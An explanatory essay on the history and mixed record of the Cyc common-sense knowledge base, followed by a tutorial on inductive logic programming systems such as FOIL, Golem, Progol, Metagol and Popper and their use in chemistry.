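Cyc had about 1.5 million assertions in 2001. Lenat gave a count of 15 million in a 2017 column for Cognitive World, and Cycorp's overview gave more than 25 million in 2021. By 2022 Lenat was describing Cyc as a system of 30 million rules. If these counts are comparable, the knowledge base took about thirty years to reach 15 million assertions and then doubled in about five.

This could be the pump starting to work, but commercial projects could also explain it. Yuxi Liu (2025), who reconstructed Cyc's history from papers, interviews and deleted web pages, suggests in the essay *Cyc* that many of the newer assertions came from such projects. It is easier to formalise a bank's written rules than to work out what everybody knows about fruit.

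Liu puts the whole effort at about 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. That is more than 13 times the labour in the 1985 estimate, although it includes work that the estimate left out, such as customers' projects. The money comes to nearly seven dollars for each of 30 million assertions, but entering an assertion cost less than that on average, because the money also paid for the inference engine and everything else the company did.

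Cyc's early costs are uncertain. Cycorp says on its website that $100 million of research money went into Cyc in its first decade. Other figures put the total at only about $60 million by 2002, including about $25 million from the US military. Lenat put the labour up to 1995 at a person-century, so Cycorp's figure would work out at a million dollars per person-year. Either that figure covers much more than staff working on Cyc, or it is wrong.

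### What customers used it for

Cycorp's customers have included the search engine Lycos, the drug company Glaxo, the bank Goldman Sachs and several US military and intelligence agencies. About half of its revenue in the decade up to 2005 came from the US government. That year, Lenat told *MIT Technology Review* that perhaps half of the company's funding pushed Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

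Only two Cyc applications have detailed public descriptions. One is the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which Cycorp built for the US government between 2004 and 2008. It held more than 200,000 assertions about some 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. An analyst could ask which terrorists were capable of learning to make which biological weapons, and the answers included Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

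The analyst typed a question in fairly formal English. Cyc matched its words and phrases against stored patterns and offered several possible query fragments. The analyst clicked on the ones that matched the intended meaning, and Cyc assembled them, searched for answers and displayed the reasoning behind each one. Data entry worked similarly. For the phrase "skating boy", the program prompted the user to specify whether it meant a boy who was skating or a boy who skated professionally. A lightly trained specialist could enter up to 100 assertions an hour.

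These figures measure Cyc's size and growth, but not how often its answers were right or whether it helped analysts do better work. In 2003, *U.S. News & World Report* reported that Cyc had suggested terrorists might send anthrax through the post, six months before someone did. The report also described another of Cyc's scenarios, in which al-Qaeda attacked the Hoover Dam, hundreds of kilometres from the sea, with a thousand trained dolphins carrying explosives. Without a list of everything Cyc predicted, nobody can tell whether the anthrax scenario was insight or one lucky guess among many.

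In the other well-documented application, which began in 2007, Cyc answered questions from heart researchers at the Cleveland Clinic. A researcher might want to find all the patients who had received a particular kind of replacement valve in 2008. The researcher described the group in restricted English and chose among Cyc's suggested interpretations, as the terrorism analysts did. Cyc then turned the result into a formal query to the clinic's database. According to a 2012 account, Cyc was one component of a wider system with a database of 120 million three-part facts.

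The best numbers in Cyc's favour also come from the Cleveland Clinic project. Lenat said in 2019 that it had needed about 120,000 new assertions, roughly 0.5% of the knowledge base. Of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions, 95% were already in the knowledge base. Lenat had promised this kind of reuse, and a company starting from nothing would have had to write some equivalent of that knowledge.

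The 95% figure does not measure how much common sense the task needed, though. A program can use an assertion simply because it is available, even if a shorter chain of reasoning would have given the same answer. Much of the reused material may also have been ordinary classification, such as which procedures count as surgery, and medical databases often have that already. Cycorp could have tested this by removing the general knowledge and rerunning the same queries, but it has not published such a test.

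Project Halo, a competition funded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, came closer to a controlled comparison. *Project Halo* (Friedland et al., 2004) reports that teams from Cycorp, the research institute SRI International and the German company Ontoprise each encoded about 70 pages of advanced high-school chemistry. The organisers then gave the three programs exam questions the teams had not seen, and marked the explanations as well as the answers. All three programs did about as well as the median human candidate.

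The result was respectable for Cyc because it showed that Cycorp's staff could encode a technical subject well enough for a program to solve new problems in it. It was also disappointing, because the other two teams managed the same without two decades of prior work on common sense. Chemistry exams may not require much everyday knowledge, in which case this was a poor test of Cyc's main claim, though Cycorp was free to propose a better one.

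### Cyc outside the company

The plan to recruit the public began with OpenCyc, a free version that Cycorp released in 2001. It consisted mainly of the upper part of the ontology. Lenat intended to move the rest of Cyc into it over time, with a delay of two to two and a half years, but that never happened. The last version came out in 2012, and Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in early 2017, explaining that it had diverged from Cyc and that people were confusing the two. ResearchCyc, a fuller version for academics, ended in about 2019.

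Cycorp also tried an online game in 2005. Players judged whether statements were true, false or nonsensical, and their scores depended on whether they agreed with the majority. Lenat said some people played for 50 hours a month, but there is no public figure for how many assertions the game produced.

Outsiders who got access to Cyc found it hard to use. *Usability of Upper Level Ontologies* (Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, 2010) describes the difficulty of placing knowledge in the right microtheory in ResearchCyc. Every microtheory appeared directly under the most general one, even if it also belonged several levels further down. The clothing microtheory, for example, appeared both directly under the most general one and under the one for manufactured objects. Even a trained specialist who knew Cyc's ontology could easily take several minutes to choose the right microtheory. At that pace,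 volunteers were unlikely to supply tens of millions of assertions.

### Critics and defenders

Cyc had critics by 1993, when the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed a set of reviews of Lenat and Guha's book about it, followed by a reply from Guha and Lenat. The reply contains a forecast that proved more accurate than any in the table. They wrote that the most promising short-term uses were "relatively 'mundane'" ones, such as smarter spreadsheets, better access to scattered databases and targeted marketing, rather than traditional AI problems. Much of what Cycorp later sold was help with querying databases.

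By the 2010s many researchers considered Cyc a failure. In a 2015 book, the machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, thought this harsh but reported that a similar view was common even among people who study knowledge representation. He said that anyone asked what interesting thing had been done with Cyc would have little to say. He suggested that Cycorp choose its own task, as IBM had chosen the quiz show *Jeopardy!* for its Watson program, and show Cyc doing something impressive.

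Davis and Marcus had been more cautious the year before. They argued that there was too little public evidence to judge Cyc, and that outsiders could not even tell what share of its knowledge was common sense. Marcus later wrote the 2023 paper with Lenat that presented Cyc as a model of trustworthy reasoning. Liu concludes more bluntly that there is still no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc after 40 years.

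Lenat defended Cyc partly by pointing to Cycorp's survival. He said that the company had been profitable from the start, had never taken on debt and belonged almost entirely to its employees. Few AI companies of its age have such a record, and its customers presumably got something for their money. At a meeting of expert-system pioneers in 2018, however, someone speaking for Cyc said that Cycorp was effectively an expert-systems company, the last large one still in business. Cyc was originally meant to get beyond expert systems. Cycorp's solvency shows that it could build useful software with Cyc, but many firms build useful software without claiming a route to general intelligence.

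In 1995 Lenat recalled that he had thought the project had little chance of success, but had started it because he saw no alternative. He expected experience to show whether users needed Cyc at all or could do nearly as well with something simpler.

Lenat died in 2023. In late 2024 Cycorp's website still advertised a team in Austin that would bring machine reasoning to the world. For the 2025 essay, Liu wrote to ask the company who led it, how large the knowledge base was and whether Cyc had taken any standard language tests, but got no reply. The public record for 2025 and 2026 therefore contains little about Cycorp beyond its own marketing.

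### Why did Cyc not learn by reading?

The time needed to write rules partly explains the shortfall. Lenat estimated that each rule took about 80 minutes, including getting the knowledge from people and testing the result. At that rate, a person-century of work yields about 150,000 rules, so most of the first million assertions must have been much simpler. Cycorp rarely had more than a couple of hundred staff, so it could not have entered 100 million assertions by 2007 without outside help.

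Cyc's makers planned for each batch of knowledge to make the next one easier to add, until the program did most of the work. Lenat and Marcus wrote in 2023 that games and language tools had sped up entry, but people still checked by hand that each axiom was true by default, as general as possible and in the right microtheory. It is hard to blame forty years of slow entry only on the work involved, because the theory predicted that this work would shrink.

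In his last account, Lenat blamed language. To learn from a sentence, Cyc had to translate it into CycL. The fastest method looked for keywords. A slower one used templates with blanks, such as "X was involved in kidnapping Y", which marks X as the perpetrator and Y as the victim. Another template interpreted "the heart of" followed by a city as the city centre. The slowest method analysed the grammar of the whole sentence with hand-written rules and then built up its meaning piece by piece.

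Early reported results were promising. In 1994 Guha and Lenat wrote that Cyc's grammar module could properly handle about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. Cyc could usually work out the meaning of those sentences too, if it already had all the names in them. In *Common Sense Reasoning* (2006), Panton and colleagues described a system that searched for text, translated it into CycL and used Cyc to check the result. Human reviewers judged about half of the translated sentences correct.

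The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that Cyc got worse. The second is what matters for learning by reading. A program that adds one false statement for each true one will soon be reasoning from false statements, so a person has to review every line. Cyc's own checks, such as rejecting any statement that someone's mother is a number, had already filtered the output before the reviewers saw it.

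Published examples of translated English sentences are also few and simple. Liu found only four that Cycorp had shown in three decades. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt recorded the earliest, "A girl is on a white lounge chair", after visiting the project in 1994. Another was "Bill Clinton sleeps." None of the four contains a metaphor, a joke or an idiom.

Yet common sense was meant to solve the problem of understanding language. Lenat illustrated this in 1995 with "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box". In the first sentence "pen" must mean an enclosure, because a writing pen is too small to hold a box. He wrote that the choice goes "from impossible to trivial" for anyone who already knows a few things about boxes and pens. He made the same argument with "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", where "they" means the police but would mean the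 demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated".

A program that knows the facts still has to work out which of its millions of facts bear on a sentence, and to do so for every ambiguous word at once. Five words with three meanings each allow 243 readings, before the program considers what the pronouns refer to or how the phrases attach to one another. Lenat kept using sentences about the police and the demonstrators to show why machines needed Cyc, but Cycorp never published Cyc's score on a standard collection of them. Cyc did get stuck on language, but the difficulty of language doesn't excuse this, since the project's founding argument was that enough common sense would make language manageable.

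Some former employees have offered another explanation in anonymous posts on the discussion site Hacker News. They describe a thoughtful company that solved hard technical problems, but they also say programmers wrote special-purpose code to meet deadlines, sometimes the night before a demonstration. According to one account, Lenat believed that Cyc had derived the answers this code produced from general principles, and nobody told him otherwise. Another former employee suspected that some customers would have done better with a system built only for their problem.

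Nobody outside Cycorp can verify these posts, and people who leave a company may have grievances. But the posts fit what Cycorp has published about its growing number of specialised reasoners. Such shortcuts would make Cyc look more general than it was, and would have taken up time that the staff could have spent teaching Cyc to read. They cannot explain why teaching it to read was so difficult.

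Cycorp's secrecy made this harder to judge. Outsiders could not inspect the full system, repeat its results or point out its errors, and between 2014 and 2016 the company removed most of its tutorials and technical documents from the web. Open criticism might have exposed Cyc's difficulty with language sooner. But secrecy doesn't explain why Cycorp's own staff, who had the complete system, apparently never got it to teach itself by reading. If they had, the company would have had a strong commercial reason to show it.

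The remaining premise is that a machine must start with a large stock of hand-written common sense before it can learn much from text. Language models learned to handle ordinary text without such a stock, which is evidence that it is not necessary. Cyc is evidence that it is not sufficient either, at least at 30 million assertions.

More knowledge did help in limited ways. Sarjant and colleagues (2009), in *"All You Can Eat" Ontology-Building*, used simple pattern-matching to guess new facts from Wikipedia, then used Cyc to reject those that conflicted with its existing knowledge. This increased the common-sense knowledge in ResearchCyc by about 30%. It worked because much of Wikipedia is laid out in categories and fact boxes, so the program didn't have to interpret the prose.

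Cyc never reached the 100 million assertions that Lenat called for in 2001, so nobody has tested the idea at full size. At its long-run rate of growth, doubling about every six years, Cyc would get there in the early 2030s. But Lenat had earlier named thresholds of one million and ten million, and Cyc passed both without starting to learn from ordinary text on its own.

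## How does inductive logic programming learn rules from examples?

An inductive logic programming system searches for general rules that account for a set of examples, whereas Cyc's staff wrote such rules by hand. People write the examples in logic, so the system avoids the translation from English that hindered Cyc. Its main difficulty is the enormous number of possible rules it has to search.

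### The learning problem

The system starts with background knowledge B, a set of positive examples E+ and a set of negative examples E−. The positive examples are true statements and the negative examples are false ones. The system has to find a hypothesis H, which is a set of clauses, that meets two conditions:

- B and H together entail every example in E+.
- B and H together entail none of the examples in E−.

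A hypothesis H covers an example e if H and the background knowledge B together entail e, written B ∪ H ⊨ e. The learner looks for an H that covers every example in the positive set E+ and none in the negative set E−.

Suppose that B contains six facts about a family:

```
parent(ann, mary)     female(ann)
parent(ann, tom)      female(mary)
parent(tom, eve)      female(eve)
```

The positive examples are `daughter(mary, ann)` and `daughter(eve, tom)`. The negative examples are `daughter(tom, ann)`, `daughter(eve, ann)` and `daughter(ann, mary)`, because Tom is Ann's son, Eve is her granddaughter and Ann is Mary's mother. With a comma for "and", one solution is:

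`daughter(X, Y) if female(X), parent(Y, X)`

Both conditions hold for Mary and Ann and for Eve and Tom, but at least one of them fails for each negative example.

The clauses in H can be about a different predicate from the one in the examples. In a 1994 survey of the field, Muggleton and Luc De Raedt imagine a learner who knows that a grandfather is the father of a parent, but not what a parent is. The learner also knows that Henry is Jane's father and that Jane is John's mother. When told that Henry is John's grandfather, the learner can guess the missing clause: X is a parent of Y if X is the mother of Y.

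Real examples often contain mistakes, so there may be no sensible hypothesis that meets both conditions. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) explains that most systems therefore look for a hypothesis that covers as many positive and as few negative examples as possible.

### Why the system needs limits

A hypothesis can satisfy both conditions just by repeating the two positive examples, but it would then be no help with any other family. Since many hypotheses can fit the same examples, a learner must prefer some to others before it sees any data. This preference is called its inductive bias.

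Most systems prefer short hypotheses because a short rule that covers many examples is less likely to fit them by accident. But Cropper and Dumančić cite Domingos, who pointed out that when two hypotheses fit the training examples equally well, the shorter one is not always more accurate on new cases.

Systems also need a language bias, which is a limit on the clauses they may consider. Otherwise the search could go on forever, because there is always a longer clause to try. For example, a clause could require that X is a parent of someone, who is a parent of someone else, and so on.

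A common form of language bias is the mode declaration. It lists the predicates that may appear in the head or body of a clause, the types of their arguments and how often the system may use them. For example, a user can declare that `parent` relates two people and that the system should look for at most two parents of any child. Another form is the metarule, a template that fixes the shape of a clause and leaves its predicates open. The "chain" metarule is:

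`P(A, B) if Q(A, C), R(C, B)`

If P is `grandparent` and both Q and R are `parent`, this becomes the clause that defines a grandparent.

Even a tightly limited search can be very large. Suppose the background knowledge has ten predicates that each relate two things, and a clause may use four variables. Each predicate has two places to fill with any of the four variables, so there are 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 possible conditions. The number of bodies with at most three conditions, for one fixed head, is:

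1 + 160 + 12,720 + 669,920 = 682,801

The four terms count the bodies with zero, one, two and three conditions. A hypothesis may need two such clauses, and there are about 2.3 × 10¹¹ possible pairs. A computer that tested a million pairs a second would need 2.7 days to try them all, and at the same rate it would need nearly 1,700 years to try every set of three clauses. Some of these clauses differ only in the names of their variables, but removing the duplicates would at most halve the number of clauses.

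*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) gives a formula for the size of the search. With b predicates of a arguments each, v variables and at most m conditions, the number of non-empty bodies is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(b × vᵃ, i) for i from 1 to m. With 1,000 predicates instead of ten, a single clause would have about 680 billion possible bodies, a million times as many. Extra background knowledge can therefore make learning harder, which is a serious problem for common sense, where almost any concept might be relevant.

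A stricter language bias makes the search smaller but may exclude the right answer, so the user has to know roughly what the answer looks like before the search starts. Cropper and Dumančić call this trade-off one of the main obstacles to wider use of inductive logic programming.

### General and specific clauses

Systems can avoid testing every hypothesis because some clauses are more general than others. Adding a condition to a clause never makes it cover more examples. If a clause fails to cover a positive example, every more specific version will also fail to cover it. If a clause covers a negative example, every more general version will too.

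The usual test of whether one clause is more general than another is θ-subsumption, which Gordon Plotkin introduced around 1970. It treats a clause as a set of literals. A literal is a predicate with its arguments, such as `female(X)`, or the negation of such an expression. The clause "head if body" means that the head is true or at least one condition in the body is false, so its set contains the head and the negation of each condition.

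A substitution, written θ, replaces variables with other variables or with names, and Cθ is the clause C after this replacement. Clause C θ-subsumes clause D if there is a substitution θ such that every literal in Cθ also appears in D (Cθ ⊆ D). For example, `daughter(X, Y) if parent(Y, X)` θ-subsumes `daughter(eve, tom) if female(eve), parent(tom, eve)`, with X replaced by `eve` and Y by `tom`.

If C subsumes D, then C entails D, but C can also entail D without subsuming it. The rule "if n is in the set, then n + 1 is in the set" entails "if n is in the set, then n + 2 is in the set", because applying the first rule twice gives the second. But no substitution turns the first rule into part of the second, so the first does not subsume the second. Systems still use subsumption because a program can always determine whether one clause subsumes another, though this may be slow. No program can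 do the same for entailment between all clauses.

Plotkin also worked out how to find the least general generalisation of two clauses, which is the most specific clause that subsumes both. The procedure is as follows:

1. Pair each literal in one clause with each literal in the other that has the same predicate and is on the same side of "if".
2. Compare the arguments of each pair. Keep an argument that is the same in both, and replace two different names with a variable.
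3. Whenever the same two names meet again in the same order, use the same variable.

Take these two clauses:

```
daughter(mary, ann) if female(mary), parent(ann, mary)
daughter(eve, tom)  if female(eve),  parent(tom, eve)
```

In the heads, `mary` meets `eve` and becomes X, while `ann` meets `tom` and becomes Y. This gives `daughter(X, Y)`. The two `female` conditions again pair `mary` with `eve`, so they become `female(X)`. The two `parent` conditions pair `ann` with `tom` and `mary` with `eve`, so they become `parent(Y, X)`. The result is:

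`daughter(X, Y) if female(X), parent(Y, X)`

The third step links the conditions to the head. Without it, the result would be `daughter(X, Y) if female(Z), parent(V, W)`, which makes any person the daughter of any other if somebody is female and somebody has a parent.

Two examples were enough here because the clauses contained exactly the relevant facts. A learning system has to find those facts itself.

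### Shapiro's model inference

Ehud Shapiro's Model Inference System, from 1981, starts with a very general program and repairs it whenever an example exposes a mistake. If the program cannot derive a true statement, the system adds a clause. If the program derives a false statement, the system finds the clause responsible by going back through the derivation and asking the user which intermediate statements are true.

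Suppose the program wrongly concludes that Ann is Dora's grandparent, using the correct definition of a grandparent and the statements that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Dora's parent. The user confirms the first statement but rejects the second, which the program had derived from the clause `parent(X, Y) if lives_with(X, Y)`. Bob does live with Dora, so the clause must be false, because its condition is true and its conclusion is not.

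The system then removes the false clause and tries more specific versions of it, which it creates with a refinement operator. This operator can add a condition or apply a substitution, for instance to make two variables the same. Muggleton and De Raedt point out that Shapiro's operator wasted time by generating the same clauses repeatedly. For example, it could reach a clause with conditions P and Q by adding P and then Q, or Q and then P.

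Shapiro's approach lets the system correct several clauses that depend on each other, but it needs a user who can answer the system's questions. That requirement is reasonable when the user is a programmer who knows what the finished program should do. The approach is less useful in scientific research, where there may be nobody who knows whether an intermediate statement is true.

### Adding one condition at a time

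FOIL, which Ross Quinlan introduced in 1990, uses a numerical score instead of a user's answers. It starts with a clause that has no conditions, such as "everyone is the daughter of everyone", and adds whichever condition most improves the score. Once the clause covers no negative examples, FOIL sets aside the positive examples covered by that clause and starts a new one for the rest.

The score is called gain:

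Gain = t × [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))]

The clause covers p₀ positive and n₀ negative cases before FOIL adds the condition, and p₁ positive and n₁ negative cases afterwards. A case is one way of filling in all the variables, so a condition with a new variable can turn one example into several cases. t is the number of the original p₀ positive cases that the clause still covers. The part in square brackets measures how much the share of positive cases has risen, and multiplying by t favours conditions that keep many of the original positive cases.

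In the family example, the clause with no conditions covers all two positive and three negative examples. Three of the conditions that FOIL could add have these scores:

| Condition | Positive cases left | Negative cases left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parent(Y, X)` | 2 | 1 | 2 × [log₂(2/3) − log₂(2/5)] = 1.47 |
| `female(X)` | 2 | 2 | 2 × [log₂(2/4) − log₂(2/5)] = 0.64 |
| `female(Y)` | 1 | 3 | 1 × [log₂(1/4) − log₂(2/5)] = −0.68 |

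Of these, FOIL would choose `parent(Y, X)`. The clause still covers the false statement that Tom is Ann's daughter. Adding `female(X)` excludes that statement, with a gain of 2 × [log₂(1) − log₂(2/3)] = 1.17, and completes the clause.

This method is fast. With 160 possible conditions, FOIL can build a three-condition body after scoring fewer than 500 of the 682,801 possible bodies.

But FOIL can miss a good clause if one of the clause's conditions is useful only together with another. Cropper and Dumančić describe this problem in TILDE, a related system that learns decision trees. Suppose a machine needs fixing when a worn part has more than three components. The condition that looks up the number of components has no gain, because every part has some number of components. TILDE therefore never adds it, and so never tests whether the number is greater than three. Users can tell TILDE to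 try certain conditions together, but they have to know which ones.

### Golem

Muggleton and Cao Feng's Golem, also from 1990, works in the opposite direction. It starts with examples and generalises them using Plotkin's method. Because an example such as `daughter(mary, ann)` has no conditions, Golem first attaches the background facts to it:

`daughter(mary, ann) if parent(ann, mary), parent(ann, tom), parent(tom, eve), female(ann), female(mary), female(eve)`

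It does the same for `daughter(eve, tom)` and then finds the least general generalisation of the two clauses. The result is called a relative least general generalisation because it is relative to the background knowledge.

The result includes the two useful conditions, `female(X)` and `parent(Y, X)`, among many others. Each clause has three `parent` facts and three `female` facts, and pairing them across the two clauses gives nine conditions of each kind, or 18 in total. Generalising the result with a third example could give 54 conditions. With 1,000 facts about a single predicate, two examples would give a million. Many of these conditions are redundant, and Golem removes as many as it can without covering negative examples.

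If the background knowledge includes general rules, it may entail infinitely many facts, and the generalisation can then be infinite. Golem avoids this with a language bias that limits how far a chain of new variables can extend from the head. Each new variable must also have only one possible value once the earlier ones are known. A clause can therefore mention a person's mother but not a person's child, because there may be several children. These restrictions keep the clauses manageable but exclude many ordinary relations.

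### Progol and the bottom clause

Muggleton's Progol, from 1995, uses a single example to work out which conditions are worth trying. It is based on a simple rearrangement. If B and H together entail an example e, then whenever B is true and e is false, H must be false. In symbols:

B ∧ H ⊨ e is equivalent to B ∧ ¬e ⊨ ¬H

The program would have to guess H to use the left side, but it already has B and ¬e on the right, so it can work out what follows from them by ordinary deduction. Muggleton called this method inverse entailment.

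Progol derives the simple statements that follow from B and ¬e, within the limits of its mode declarations. It joins them with "and" and negates the result. This gives the bottom clause, which is the most specific clause that would explain the example. For `daughter(mary, ann)`, using only facts about Mary and Ann and replacing the names with variables, the bottom clause is:

`daughter(X, Y) if female(X), female(Y), parent(Y, X)`

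The body includes everything the program can derive about Mary and Ann, even if nobody entered it directly. If B also had a rule that parents are ancestors, the body would include `ancestor(Y, X)`.

Progol then searches only among clauses more general than the bottom clause. Here it can keep or drop each of the three conditions, which gives eight possible bodies. Aleph, a later system based on Progol, scores each candidate by default as the number of positive examples it covers minus the negative ones. The clause with only `parent(Y, X)` scores 2 − 1 = 1, and the full bottom clause scores 1 − 0 = 1 because it excludes Eve and Tom. The correct clause scores 2 − 0 = 2.

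Progol combines the advantages of FOIL and Golem. It builds clauses from general to specific, as FOIL does, but each clause it tries covers at least the example it started from. The bottom clause can still become very long if the mode declarations allow it to include friends of friends or relatives of relatives.

FOIL, Golem and Progol all learn one clause at a time, which makes recursive definitions difficult. A recursive definition uses a predicate to define itself, as in this definition of an ancestor:

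```
ancestor(X, Y) if parent(X, Y)
ancestor(X, Y) if parent(X, Z), ancestor(Z, Y)
```

The second clause explains the example that Ann is Eve's ancestor only if the system already has the fact that Tom is Eve's ancestor. To learn this clause, the system therefore needs suitable examples of both clauses, which a user may not think to provide. Without recursion, the system would need separate clauses for parents, grandparents and every earlier generation.

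### Inventing a predicate

All the clauses so far use predicates that a person supplied. Predicate invention lets a system create new ones. Muggleton and colleagues made this practical in the 2010s with meta-interpretive learning, which they implemented in Metagol. Metagol tries to prove each positive example and adds whatever clauses it needs to complete the proof, as long as each new clause fits a metarule.

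Cropper and Dumančić illustrate this with a family in which the background knowledge says who is whose mother or father, but has no predicate for "parent". The system has to learn the definition of a grandparent. It begins with the example `grandparent(ann, amelia)` and goes through these steps:

1. It looks for the statement in the background knowledge and doesn't find it.
2. It tries the chain metarule with P as `grandparent`. It now needs a person C and predicates Q and R such that `Q(ann, C)` and `R(C, amelia)` are true.
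3. It finds that Ann is Amy's mother and Amy is Amelia's mother. C is therefore Amy, and both Q and R are `mother`.
4. It saves the clause `grandparent(A, B) if mother(A, C), mother(C, B)`.

The other examples include a father's mother, a mother's father and a father's father. If Metagol continued in the same way, it would end up with four clauses, one for each combination. But it looks for the hypothesis with the fewest clauses. It starts by allowing only one and raises the limit by one each time it fails. With each increase, it also makes another new predicate name available. With three clauses it succeeds:

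```
grandparent(A, B)   if grandparent_1(A, C), grandparent_1(C, B)
grandparent_1(A, B) if mother(A, B)
grandparent_1(A, B) if father(A, B)
```

The new predicate `grandparent_1` means "parent". Metagol introduced it because it shortened the hypothesis from 12 literals to seven. The system can then reuse the predicate to learn other relations, such as aunt or cousin. The predicate's name is arbitrary, so a person has to read its clauses to recognize the concept.

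This invented predicate is an abbreviation. Replacing it with its definition would give back the four longer clauses, so it does not let the system express anything new. It still matters for learning, because a good abbreviation can let the system find a hypothesis that would otherwise take too long to search for. However, inventing a predicate cannot supply missing information, such as who someone's father was if the background knowledge did not include it.

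Inventing predicates is difficult because a system has to decide when to add one, how many arguments to give it and whether to keep it. Metagol simplifies these decisions by using metarules and searching for the shortest hypothesis. A metarule can also repeat its head predicate in its body, so Metagol can learn recursive definitions, sometimes from a single example.

However, users must choose suitable metarules, because too many make the search too long and too few may leave no solution to find. The basic version of Metagol also cannot handle incorrect examples, because it has to prove every positive example, including any that are false.

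### Learning from failed hypotheses

Cropper and Morel's Popper, from 2020, learns from the hypotheses that fail. They named it after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that science advances by refuting hypotheses. The program repeats three stages:

1. **Generate.** A constraint solver, which is a program that finds combinations satisfying a list of restrictions, proposes a hypothesis.
2. **Test.** An interpreter for the logic programming language Prolog checks the hypothesis against the examples.
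3. **Constrain.** If the hypothesis fails, Popper adds restrictions that stop the solver from proposing others that must fail for the same reason.

In the family example, suppose Popper tests `daughter(X, Y) if parent(Y, X)`. This is too general because it falsely implies that Tom is Ann's daughter. Adding more clauses cannot remove that conclusion, so Popper rules out every hypothesis that contains this clause or a more general one. It can still add a condition to the clause, which is how it will reach the correct answer.

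Next, suppose it tests `daughter(X, Y) if female(Y)`. This is too specific because it misses Eve, whose parent Tom is not female. Adding conditions would only make it cover less. Popper therefore rules out every hypothesis made up entirely of this clause and more specific versions of it. It can still combine one of those versions with a different clause that covers Eve and Tom. (The failed clause also covers negative examples, so the restriction for clauses that are too general applies to it as well.)

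Popper can rule out even more when a hypothesis covers no positive examples. The clause `daughter(X, Y) if parent(X, Y)` has the relation backwards, so it covers neither Mary and Ann nor Eve and Tom. A non-recursive hypothesis that contains this clause, or a more specific version of it, would work just as well without it, so Popper can ignore all such hypotheses. It can't do the same for recursive hypotheses, because a clause that covers no example by itself may be needed by another clause.

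These restrictions save a lot of testing. In the earlier calculation with 160 possible conditions, a clause with one condition has at least 12,720 more specific versions. If a test shows that this clause covers no positive examples, that one result rules out more than 8.6 billion of the 233 billion pairs of clauses. A failed clause with two conditions has as few as 158 more specific versions, so its failure rules out far fewer pairs. *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) gives this as part of the reason Popper tries small hypotheses first. This order also means that the first solution it finds is the shortest.

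Cropper and Morel demonstrate the process with eight possible programs for finding the last letter of a word. Popper first tries taking the first letter, which is wrong for both "laura" and "penelope", and this failure rules out two other programs. It then tries the second letter, which happens to be right for both names but also gives "m" for "emma", a negative example. This failure rules out two more programs. Its third attempt reverses the word and takes the first letter, which works.

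Without the negative example about "emma", the second attempt would have succeeded. Popper can guarantee the shortest hypothesis that fits its examples, but those examples have to rule out the incorrect hypotheses.

Popper can work in spaces with too many possible clauses to list, because it does not list them all in advance. In one of Cropper and Morel's experiments, the language bias allowed about 10¹⁶ clauses. Later versions can learn from examples that contain errors and can invent predicates, which the original version could not do. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) kept the testing stage but replaced the constraint solver with a language model that proposes the clauses.

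## What did inductive logic programming achieve, and how close did it come to common sense?

The best-known results of inductive logic programming are in chemistry and biology. Molecules and metabolic pathways suit the method because scientists already describe them as objects and relations. Attempts to apply it to everyday knowledge were fewer and much less successful.

### Predicting which chemicals cause mutations

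Mutagenic chemicals damage DNA. Nitroaromatic compounds, which occur in car exhaust and many industrial processes, vary widely in how mutagenic they are, and the highly mutagenic ones can cause cancer. Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues (1996), in *Theories for mutagenicity*, used 230 of these compounds to test the conjecture that inductive logic programming predicts significantly better than methods that rely on a fixed list of attributes, at least where the data have a natural structure.

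A team of chemists had already described each compound with four attributes. Two were properties of the whole molecule: its tendency to dissolve in oil rather than water, and an energy level of its electrons. The chemists had devised the other two for this set of compounds. One marked molecules with three or more fused rings, and the other marked five compounds called acenthrylenes, which were much less active than expected, for no known reason. A regression equation based on these attributes worked for 188 compounds but not for the other 42.

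Progol received the two whole-molecule properties and, instead of the two special attributes, about 12,200 facts about atoms and the bonds between them. In a second version, it also received definitions of basic chemical concepts, such as benzene rings and nitro groups. Each method then classified compounds outside its training data as active or inactive.

| Method | Correct on the 188 compounds | Correct on the 42 compounds |
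|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common class | 66% | 69% |
| Linear regression | 89% | 67% |
| Neural network | 89% | 69% |
| Decision tree | 88% | 83% |
| Progol, atoms and bonds only | 82% | 83% |
| Progol, with elementary concepts | 88% | 83% |

On the 188 compounds, Progol only matched the other methods. On the 42 difficult ones it got 35 right, seven more than regression, which did slightly worse than guessing. But the decision tree matched Progol's score of 83% on these compounds even without the two special attributes, so it needed no information about molecular structure. Srinivasan and colleagues replaced their conjecture with a weaker claim, that inductive logic programming performs about as well as the alternatives and needs only modest background knowledge.

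The better argument for Progol is the rule it found. Its whole theory for the 42 compounds was a single clause about a five-membered aromatic ring with a conjugated double bond. Chemists had not used this structure as a warning sign before. The researchers suggested that the double bond stabilises the ring and gives the compound more time to reach its target. Progol also found that all five acenthrylenes had a five-membered ring and an electron energy level of −1.145 or below. A rule based on 42 compounds could be a coincidence, but a chemist can read it and test it on new compounds.

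### The robot scientists

Muggleton, Ross King and their colleagues next connected a logic program to a laboratory robot. They worked on yeast, whose genes carry the instructions for making the enzymes that drive the reactions a cell needs to grow. A yeast strain that lacks a gene may grow only if it is given the nutrient that the missing enzyme would have helped to make.

The program had a logical model of one small part of yeast metabolism that did not include which gene produced which enzyme. Progol worked out which missing facts would explain how different strains grew. This reasoning is called abduction. Its hypotheses are particular facts, such as "this gene produces that enzyme", rather than general rules like those induced in the family examples.

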